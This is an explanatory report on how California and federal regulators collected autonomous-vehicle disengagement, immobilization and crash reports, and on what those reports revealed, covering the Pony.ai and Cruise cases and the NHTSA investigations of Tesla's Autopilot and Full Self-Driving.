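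The 2026 rules let the DMV look beyond a company's description of its software when deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. The department can now use any relevant information, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. Companies' reports to the DMV still exclude genuine Level 2 systems.

The largest exclusion from disengagement reporting was driving under a deployment permit. Companies needed this permit to charge passengers, so as a robotaxi service grew, more of its driving was excluded. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the State Assembly's paper. All the state's permit holders together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

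### Stalled cars

Disengagement reports missed one kind of failure because they counted only deactivations of the automated system. When a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't determine how to proceed, the system may remain engaged, in which case there is no disengagement to report. The California DMV acknowledged in its April 2025 *Initial Statement of Reasons* that companies did not have to report these immobilizations.

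The DMV wrote that it began receiving reports of stopped cars as driverless operations expanded in 2021 and 2022. The finding that the department relied on social media and the news is a judgment by State Assembly staff, not an admission by the DMV. But in both accounts, the information did not come from a mandatory disclosure.

San Francisco officials had other evidence, from 911 calls. In a January 2023 letter to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority described a series of calls about stopped and erratic cars. Stopped cars blocked streets for minutes to hours, often downtown or on transit routes. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the incidents, because most reported ones happened late at night, when few people were around, and many people would not think to call 911.

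*CA AB3061*, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to report unplanned stops every quarter. In April 2025, the DMV still described immobilizations as unreported. For several years, then, a company could file a complete and accurate disengagement report that gave officials no sign its cars were blocking streets.

### What the reports could still tell a careful reader

The counts were more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, 0.18 in 2017 and, by Waymo's own account, 0.09 in 2018. If the company kept its definition, roads and driver instructions roughly constant, the trend is evidence that its software improved. Cruise's thirteenfold improvement in 2017 is also more credible than a comparison between Cruise and Bosch, since about 95% of Cruise's miles were in the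 same city. Apple changed its definition partway through, so its earlier and later counts are not comparable.

Descriptions of causes could reveal more than totals. Apple divided its 76,557 early events into 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements. It then sorted the software problems into failures to perceive the surroundings, plan a path, control the car or pass messages between parts of the system. Templeton noticed that Waymo's report included a few disengagements in which the car's perception system had missed something. An official could ask what the car had missed and whether Waymo had fixed the problem, without needing to know how Waymo's overall rate compared with Cruise's.

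The DMV says it used the reports in much this way. In April 2025, it described them as a basis for conversations with manufacturers about development and fixes, and it planned to use them to summarize a company's testing when the company applied for a driverless permit. These conversations may have made some cars safer, but the DMV did not identify a permit decision, restriction or fix that resulted from them, so its account does not meet the test for informing oversight.

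### Why the DMV changed its mind

The DMV first intended to strengthen disengagement reporting. Its April 2025 proposal would have made the reports monthly and introduced standard categories, including one for any case where the test driver thought it appropriate to switch off the autonomous mode. Companies would have had to report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations" about whether a crash was likely. They could have left out only expected disengagements, either during a planned test or when the car reached the limits of the area and conditions it was designed for.

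That would have solved part of the comparability problem. Alder would have had to report nearly all of its 100 takeovers, including the 60 it judged unnecessary based on its replays. But the count would then have included many harmless events, and companies with cautious drivers would have looked worse. Limiting reports to dangerous events would tend to reduce this problem, but it would give companies more room to decide what was dangerous.

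According to the California DMV's final statement, the industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting" and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety. Commenters said that drivers often disengaged for routine or discretionary reasons and that immobilizations and system failures covered the important cases. In December 2025, the DMV published a revised proposal that dropped disengagement reporting, and the repeal took effect on April 28, 2026.

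The department accepted the industry's criticism, but its explanation of the repeal cites companies' comments and no analysis of the reports it had been collecting for a decade. It also says the old rule required companies to report routine deactivations, which the rule's text did not do. Apple's figures and Cruise's crashes both support the repeal despite these weaknesses, but the explanation gives little evidence that officials had tested the measure and found it inadequate.

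### The measures that replaced it

The new system splits the old count into several types of event and extends some reporting to cars in public use. In the table, Level 3, 4 and 5 cars all drive themselves, but only Level 3 cars need a person ready to take over.

| Measure | What counts | Which cars | How often companies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and a person takes over in response | Test cars with a safety driver; deployed Level 3 cars | Monthly in testing; quarterly in deployment |
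| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it in person or remotely | Driverless test cars; deployed Level 4 and 5 cars | Monthly in testing; quarterly in deployment |
| Hard braking | A car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Test cars only | Monthly |
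| Miles traveled | Miles on public roads, in autonomous mode for test cars | Test and deployed cars | Monthly in testing; quarterly in deployment |

The system-failure measure depends on what caused a takeover, whereas Apple classed a disengagement as important based on its possible consequences. A takeover caused by a malfunction now counts even on an empty road, but one caused by a dangerous decision may not count if the software was otherwise running normally. In Alder's near miss, the software misidentified a cyclist. Alder could call this a malfunction that prevented reliable driving, or say that every component worked and the software made a poor prediction. The definition includes "degraded" performance, which favors reporting, but the company still decides first whether an event qualifies.

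Counting hard-braking events takes less judgment, because a computer can apply the thresholds to the car's speed data. The DMV's first version of the measure covered all public roads and set nearly the same braking threshold as the later one, about half the acceleration of gravity. The department then excluded roads with speed limits below 35 mph, partly because reports of "benign safety maneuvers" might mislead the public. It reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The exclusion also removes many city streets where cars share the road with cyclists and pedestrians. Because the measure covers cars in autonomous mode, an emergency stop by the safety driver appears not to count on any road.

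The DMV offered more research for this measure than for the repeal. It cited a 2021 analysis by Mao and colleagues of data from a national highway research program, which found that a threshold of 0.47 times gravity best identified problematic drivers. A 2018 literature review by Kamla and colleagues found that thresholds for passenger cars in cities were generally around 0.5 times gravity. These studies support the choice of threshold for human drivers, whose hard braking often means that they noticed a danger late. An automated car may brake hard for that reason, but it may also be responding properly to another driver's mistake or stopping for something that isn't there. Companies must report the type of object that triggered the braking, which should help separate these cases. The DMV dropped a proposed requirement to explain all the contributing factors and any fix, because companies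 would have had to review each event by hand.

Immobilization reports address the most obvious gap in the old rule. Companies must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a car doesn't count as immobilized if it blocks a lane until a remote worker gives it advice and then drives on by itself. When a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the roads and eventually completed their trips. Those that restarted without a human driver would not count under the new rule, even though they had blocked traffic.

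Mileage reports make it possible to calculate the rate of these events per mile, including for deployed cars. Separate monthly totals for test cars with and without safety drivers will also make it easier to tell whether a fall in events reflects better driving or fewer miles, although they won't show how difficult the roads were.

Companies had to begin monthly reporting on August 26, 2026, and file their first quarterly reports by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Crash reporting under the new rules started immediately, but the last disengagement reports covered driving only up to November 30, 2025. The change seems to have left almost nine months in which companies did not have to report disengagements or what replaced them. If Alder's near miss happened on December 3, 2025, the company would have expected to describe it in a report due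 in January 2027, but the repeal removed that duty before then.

The new series is too short to show whether companies with fewer reported failures have fewer crashes. Since the monthly reports began, the DMV has barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard." *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV acted after recent incidents. The ban is therefore not evidence that the new counts revealed a problem.

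## Did companies tell regulators the truth about serious failures?

The reports that replaced disengagement counts still depend on companies honestly reporting what went wrong. In 2021, Pony.ai reported that one of its test cars had hit a road divider in California, and the state's DMV suspended its driverless testing permit. But when Cruise briefed three regulators on another California crash in 2023, it didn't tell them that its car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

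### Pony.ai's crash report

On the morning of October 28, 2021, a Pony.ai car turned onto Fremont Boulevard in Fremont, began a lane change in autonomous mode, and hit the center divider and a traffic sign. Pony.ai described the crash in its mandatory report to the DMV, which The Robot Report quotes. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved, so the DMV might well not have heard about it from anyone else.

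On November 19, 22 days later, the DMV told Pony.ai that it was "suspending its driverless testing permit, effective immediately," according to a department statement in Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the DMV had never suspended a driverless testing permit before. Pony.ai had ten cars registered under the permit and could still test with a safety driver, according to the AI Incident Database.

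The DMV's statement shows that it suspended Pony.ai's permit, and the department can lift a suspension once a company fixes the problem. The background paper from the California State Assembly quotes a research report as saying that the DMV "swiftly revoked" the permit. The confusion may have arisen because the DMV also removed Pony.ai from its public list of permit holders.

NHTSA then opened an investigation and traced the crash to the rounding discrepancies that had shut down the driving system. Pony.ai had already corrected the code, and in March 2022 it agreed to recall the three affected vehicles.

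Pony.ai's description of the crash, as The Robot Report quotes it, does not mention the shutdown. The company may not have found the cause by the ten-day deadline, and neither agency appears to have accused it of hiding anything. The report was accurate enough for the DMV to act on, and the department linked the suspension to the "reported solo collision." The disclosure therefore meets the test for informing oversight, although the DMV did not explain which aspect of the crash concerned it.

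### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Just before 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic with the woman underneath, reaching 7 mph.

The most detailed account of the next day is in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, commissioned the investigation. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

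At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the dragging. At 6:28, employees received a link to a 45-second video of it from nine cameras. Cruise then briefed five groups of officials.

| Time, October 3 | Officials | What Cruise showed them | Did they learn of the dragging? |
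|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 a.m. | San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nobody discussed it |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that failed before the second movement | Not in the meeting; Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | Nothing; this was a phone call | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation, police and fire departments | The full video, without problems | Yes; they asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

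Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise employee's notes recorded the deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "Biggest issue candidly." The team prepared an answer in case officials asked about it. During the meeting, the video kept freezing. Wood paused it after the impact, took questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise described the rest of the video. A company lawyer who attended wrote afterward that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it got the full video.

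Accounts still differ on how much of the video the DMV saw an hour later. The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended when the car first stopped. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video "multiple times," but the Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, while one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

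A later exchange gives Cruise some support. On October 13, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording that lacked the clearest camera angles. According to Cruise employees, a DMV official objected that this was not what they had seen before and asked for "the 9 camera view." This suggests that Wood at least started the full video on October 3, but not that it played to the end. Either way, Cruise accepts that nobody told the DMV about the dragging.

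The CPUC learned even less. In a sworn declaration attached to the CPUC's (2023) case against Cruise, CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong said that a company employee told her the car had "immediately stopped" and that he did not offer her any video. The employee says he offered and she declined. Internal messages from before the dispute support his claim that he offered the video, but he agrees that he did not mention the dragging.

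Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The paralegal who drafted the first report said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required the deputy general counsel, who did know, to approve the report. Colleagues changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her in the draft, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked whether there was any news of the incident or of the woman's condition. He mistook a reply about her condition for an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates, without a lawyer's review. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on November 3, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

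Cruise says it was trying to correct early news coverage, which blamed its car for the crash and left out the Nissan. Employees said they had expected the video to "speak for itself" and had planned to answer questions about it. They also pointed out that Cruise contacted officials within hours and sent NHTSA the full video before filing its first written report.

This better explains why the company emphasized the Nissan than why it didn't mention the dragging. Wood knew by the end of the NHTSA meeting that video problems could hide the dragging, and he still did not mention the dragging to the DMV. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian," hours after senior staff knew this was misleading.

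### How the omission came to light

The California DMV wrote that it learned of the second movement only through "discussion with another government agency," which it did not name. By the evening of October 3, NHTSA had the full video and three San Francisco departments had watched it. On October 6, Forbes reported the dragging, citing the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. The DMV asked Cruise for the full video on October 10 and received it three days later.

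The omission surfaced because Cruise had given some agencies more information than others and officials compared what they knew. If every briefing had gone like the DMV's, the department might have taken much longer to find out. Another CPUC analyst, Dilgassa (2023), stated in a declaration that the CPUC received the video on October 19, only after it formally requested the information.

The federal crash form should have prevented the omission. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details," and the dragging was plainly a post-crash detail. But some Cruise employees thought the form covered only the collision itself. A more specific question, such as whether the car moved after first hitting someone, would have been harder to misread, and the paralegal might then have asked someone who knew the answer.

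California's reporting requirements had a larger gap. The state's general accident form, which Cruise filed, collects insurance information and has no space for a description. The DMV's form for autonomous vehicles has one, but Cruise concluded that this form applied only to cars under testing permits, and this car was under a deployment permit. Disengagement reports did not cover the car either. The DMV therefore relied on a meeting, a video and Cruise's willingness to explain what the video showed.

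Since April 2026, companies have had to report crashes to the DMV in the federal format under every type of permit. The company still writes the description, so a similar omission could happen again, but the DMV would have a written statement to compare with the video.

### The penalties and the question of intent

Four agencies acted against Cruise. In the table, "deferred prosecution" means prosecutors filed a charge but will not pursue it if the company meets their conditions.

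| Agency | Action | Position on intent |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, with no end date | Found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, without deciding whether it did so deliberately |
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 penalty and a duty to provide collision reports, under a settlement | Said in its initial ruling that an omission can break its rules without intent to mislead |
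| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of additional reporting | Asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed the incomplete reports |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution | Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation |

Cruise's financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. By comparison, it paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

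The CPUC set its penalty at $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had gone without a full account. Cruise had first offered $75,000. Whether the final amount was the maximum allowed, as Claims Journal (2024) described it, depends on which law the commission applied. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) also cited a general provision allowing up to $100,000 per offense, counting each day separately. If that provision applied, the penalty for the same 15 days could have reached $1.5 million. However, the commission had given Cruise until October 19 to answer its request for information, and Cruise met that deadline.

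In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also said it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details about the automated system's role or performance to four of them. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the additions suggest that the October reports were not the only incomplete ones.

The findings of Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors are the hardest to reconcile. In January 2024 the law firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had sought to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

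The two conclusions concern different questions. Quinn Emanuel considered whether employees had tried to deceive regulators across a series of meetings and reports. The charge concerned a false record submitted to NHTSA, and intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than intent to hide a fact. Cruise made its admission in a deal that let it avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence. The CPUC did not test it either, and it rejected calls for an independent investigation.

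The evidence shows that several people knew officials had probably missed something important and left it to them to ask. One employee told the law firm that a colleague who had been in the DMV meeting said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask." That account is secondhand, but another employee recalled hearing of a similar remark. The evidence does not show a companywide plan to conceal the dragging. Such a plan would be hard to reconcile with sending NHTSA the full video the same day and answering the city's questions.

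Luu, an engineer who summarized the law firm's report, thinks Cruise was probably more transparent than most major technology companies would have been. If so, the case is unusual mainly because so many agencies investigated it.

### The DMV's enforcement record

The State Assembly's count of two DMV actions, against Pony.ai and Cruise, omits Kaizr's suspension. It also omits a second suspension of Pony.ai, in 2022, which the same paper describes. According to The Robot Report, the DMV was concerned about the driving records of three of Pony.ai's 71 safety drivers. The DMV therefore took at least four actions against three companies, and only two of those actions followed crashes.

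Two months before the dragging, the DMV had also chosen not to suspend Cruise. In August 2023, days after the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. Formally, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

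Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can impose such a cut without the company's consent. It can also restrict a company's hours, or require a human in the car under certain conditions. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem. The recent ban on Waymo's cars using freeways is one of these partial restrictions.

San Francisco's transportation authority had proposed a more structured system. Under its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a company would advance through five stages by meeting safety standards, and the regulator could move it back a stage if its performance declined. This would make penalties more predictable, but regulators would need reliable data to apply the standards.

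### Do all-or-nothing penalties discourage candor and enforcement?

If a regulator can only shut a company down or do nothing, it may tolerate problems that deserve a response short of a shutdown. Companies may also hide failures because admitting one could put them out of business. The California cases support the first claim better than the second.

The August 2023 negotiations are the best evidence that the DMV was reluctant to use its strongest power. Although Cruise's cars had caused repeated problems, the department settled for a measure that required the company's agreement. But the threat of suspension may have persuaded Cruise to agree. The DMV also acted quickly when it thought a crash was serious enough, suspending Pony.ai and Cruise each 22 days after a crash.

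The DMV could restrict a company without banning it entirely. In both cases, it suspended permission to run cars without drivers but let the company keep testing with safety drivers. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said the department had given Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement, which included explaining why Cruise had not initially shared complete, unedited data. The suspension still ended Cruise's driverless service in California, and the company never regained its driverless permits.

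There is less evidence that the penalties discouraged candor. Cruise had a lot to lose on October 3, when the DMV's director was due at its offices to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. But the internal messages Quinn Emanuel quotes from that day are mostly about hostile news coverage. One executive wrote, "we are under siege." Three weeks later, she said she was "so taken aback" to hear that the DMV might revoke the company's permit. The record does not show that fear of losing a permit influenced employees, though it may have influenced some.

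Companies have an incentive to withhold information about serious failures, even if it did not drive Cruise's behavior. Pony.ai reported a crash that hurt nobody and still lost its driverless permit. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been completely open, because the DMV also cited the car's dangerous behavior. A company comparing the two cases could reasonably doubt that being open would protect it.

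The 2026 powers let the DMV make that difference clearer. For example, it could limit the fleet of a company that promptly reports a dangerous fault and suspend a company that conceals one. Federal prosecutors already gave Cruise this kind of credit when they deferred prosecution, citing, among other reasons, the company's cooperation, its decision to publish the internal investigation, and the departure of the employees it had identified as responsible.

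## Did federal crash reports lead to investigations and recalls?

NHTSA's Standing General Order required the federal crash reports that Cruise left incomplete, and it also covers about a hundred other companies. Reports filed under the order prompted a large investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. More than half of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed in another investigation also came from these reports, and that investigation ended with a recall of every Tesla model equipped with Autopilot. The reports have been less useful for dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, and some of Tesla's reports reached NHTSA months after the crash.

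### How the order works

Congress had already given NHTSA the power to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions," which NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) cites as its legal basis. The agency therefore did not need a new law or a formal rulemaking to create the order. Automated driving and driver assistance systems count as motor vehicle equipment, so companies must recall them if they have a safety defect. NHTSA reasoned that it needed timely crash reports to find those defects.

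The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Drivers and independent dealers don't have to report anything.

The order covers any crash in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA says this window allows for handover time and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. The definition of "engaged", revised in 2023, also covers failed attempts to switch the system on (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

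NHTSA has changed the reporting deadlines and thresholds twice, in 2023 and 2025. Suppose a car drifts into a highway guardrail while its automation is steering. Nobody is hurt and the air bags don't deploy, but the car has to be towed. The manufacturer learns of the crash the next day.

| Version in force | If the car has a Level 2 system | If the car has an automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
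| From June 2021 | Report within one day of notice, then an update within ten days | Same as for Level 2 |
| From May 2023 | One report within five days of notice | Same as for Level 2 |
| From June 2025 | No report | Report within five days of notice |

In 2021, companies had to report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, for both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes the longer deadline for crashes that involved only a tow-away or an air bag. The order's third amendment then removed tow-aways as a reason to report Level 2 crashes.

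The 2025 version also excludes some minor crashes involving automated cars. If another driver bumps into Alder's stationary test car and does $600 of damage, Alder no longer has to include the crash in a monthly report. The company must still report the crash if its own car hits the other one.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) says an accumulation of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles prompted the investigation. The crash-reporting order was then about six weeks old and did not cover crashes that companies already knew about, so NHTSA could have learned of only the most recent of these crashes through it.

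The mandatory reports became more important later. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They examined 446 of these, dating from 2018 to August 2022, using in-car video, crash recorders and other data. The other 510 came from reports filed under the order over the following year. For those, they relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and data logs for only some.

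In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211 crashes. In 59 of those 109, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. All 109 came from the earlier group, which had fuller records. The mandatory reports added 68 frontal crashes, and NHTSA reached similar conclusions from them.

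About 39% of the mandatory reports concerned crashes that were another vehicle's fault, did not involve full use of Autopilot, or could not be classified. The share was about 40% in the earlier group of crashes, which NHTSA had examined in more depth, so the mandatory reports were no less relevant.

Tesla filed the recall in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, because Autopilot's controls might, in some circumstances, be insufficient for a system that requires constant supervision. Investigators had also tested cars, questioned other manufacturers about their systems and inspected a fatal crash in Virginia. The mandatory reports gave NHTSA more recent evidence, but its other work might have led to the same recall.

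NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

The reports are more clearly linked to a decision in the case of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers must also supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the investigation to reports made under the order. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility, and it covered about 2.4 million cars.

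By March 2026, investigators had identified nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal. Seven appeared in reports under the order, the other two came from the manufacturer, and none came from complaints to the agency, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when its cameras cannot see properly. Preparing the report may have prompted the update, or the same internal review may have led to both. Tesla later said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if those cars had been running it.

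In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage and expanded it to 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA was concerned that the system did not warn drivers in time when glare or other conditions impaired its cameras. It also planned to analyze six more crashes that Tesla had reported. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some questions. By then, the reports had led to an investigation but not to a recall.

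In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into Full Self-Driving, this time over traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites consumer complaints, mandatory reports and the media as sources. When NHTSA wrote to Tesla for information, it counted 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and four media reports. The order would naturally contribute less here, because companies have to report a car running a red light only if there was a crash.

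### Robotaxi recalls

The order covered the kind of crash that led to Pony.ai's 2022 recall. But the California DMV acted on the company's state report before NHTSA opened its investigation, so it is hard to tell whether a federal report made any difference.

The order does not require Waymo to report a robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, even though this endangers children. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's software fix for its problems with school buses, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

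NHTSA considered requiring companies to report near misses but rejected the idea. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it said the requirement would increase the burden on companies, and that it also uses complaints and media reports to decide what to investigate. NHTSA therefore depends on witnesses to learn about many of the failures it would most like to catch before anyone is hurt.

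### Why the reports cannot rank companies

NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and says it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It turned down requests to collect mileage, arguing that this would change the program's focus and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation.

Even with mileage data, the figures would not be comparable, because companies detect different shares of their crashes. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles. One receives data from its cars and learns of 80 crashes. The other relies on customers to call and learns of 20. The first would appear to have four times the crash rate of the second, although their actual rates are the same.

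Tesla receives data automatically from its cars, but NHTSA found gaps in it. The car needs a cellular connection and a working antenna, and Tesla largely receives data only when the crash sets off an air bag or similar safety device. Air bags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police report. Many of the other crashes would not have met the order's thresholds for reporting, but Tesla could miss one that sent a passenger to the hospital without deploying an air bag.

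A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office warned that Tesla's data on Full Self-Driving might therefore undercount the most serious incidents.

Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learned about crashes mainly from customers' claims. Tesla could therefore report a larger share of its crashes than they did while still missing some. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA looked at how the crashes happened, including whether an attentive driver could have avoided them. It said it did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates.

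For highly automated cars, the problem is often too many records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used the order's data to compare these cars with human drivers. In its comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it had to exclude 25% of the records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than the ones people usually report to police, which left about one record in six.

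IIHS asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage by location and keep a single, up-to-date record for each crash. California's new mileage reports may let researchers calculate better crash rates there than the federal data allow nationally.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reports to review whether the company had met its legal duties. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency had found that Tesla submitted some reports "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA (2025) said Tesla had submitted some of the late reports in one batch and others on a rolling basis.

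The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash, so a long delay between a crash and its report doesn't prove a violation. In September, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 reports and asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash. For some, Tesla had given its source as an "Internal Data Process Review," and NHTSA asked what employees had done to discover those crashes.

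Whether Tesla broke the rules could depend on whether it had received the crash data. The order defines notice as information received in any form from "any internal or external source", which seems to include unread data on Tesla's own servers. Tesla might argue that it did not yet know about a crash if nobody had looked at the data for months, but it would have a better defense if the car never managed to send the data.

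Report 13781-7181 on NHTSA's list is also one of the seven in the investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. The suspected delays therefore affected evidence about a possible defect that NHTSA was already investigating.

In its September letter, NHTSA also raised allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes the company might not have reported, and asked for a list of any such crashes. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA dropped that request and asked instead how Tesla handled complaints that the company's own data did not support. It added a demand that Tesla explain why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching "older data" that its systems had failed to flag, and moved the deadline for a reply from November 6 to November 21.

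NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding or penalty from the audit. At the maximum daily penalty, a single report six months late could cost a company about $5 million, more than three times what Cruise paid NHTSA for its incomplete reports. In March 2026, investigators examining Full Self-Driving wrote that limitations in Tesla's data and labeling could have led the company to underreport relevant crashes. They did not accuse Tesla of doing this deliberately.

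Consumer Reports objected that companies can avoid reporting crashes by not collecting data. NHTSA has kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not just the car's data. That response covers a company that ignores a lawsuit or news report, but not one that could collect crash data and chooses not to.

### What companies may keep confidential

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report from the public: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. To have part of the narrative withheld, a company must mark the specific words and justify the request. NHTSA keeps properly claimed material confidential until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

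NHTSA's investigators can still read the full report, so confidentiality mainly affects people outside the agency. These include state regulators, because federal law prevents NHTSA from sharing the confidential material with state governments. IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives and questioned why road names were missing when other crash databases include them.

Consumer Reports thinks crash details should "rarely, if ever" be confidential, though it accepts that some technical details are trade secrets. Competitors might learn from a crash narrative how a company's software interpreted the scene, and they could compare version names across many crashes to learn which release had trouble with which situations. But outside researchers would need the same information to judge whether an update had fixed a problem.

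NHTSA could publish much more about the crashes while still protecting most trade secrets. Alder, for instance, could describe where its car was, what it hit and whether it kept moving afterward without explaining how its software works. In 2025, NHTSA told companies to keep their confidentiality requests "narrowly tailored," a step toward more disclosure, but it did not require them to publish these facts.

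Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their answers to follow-up inquiries confidential. Tesla did so when the agency asked about its robotaxi service in Austin, and no public version of its response was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

### The argument over narrower reporting

NHTSA said it changed the order in 2025 to focus on the kinds of reports that had most informed its investigations. After reviewing thousands of reports, it thought those about minor "fender bender" crashes were less likely to be useful. It also wanted to reduce paperwork, and now estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the earlier version.

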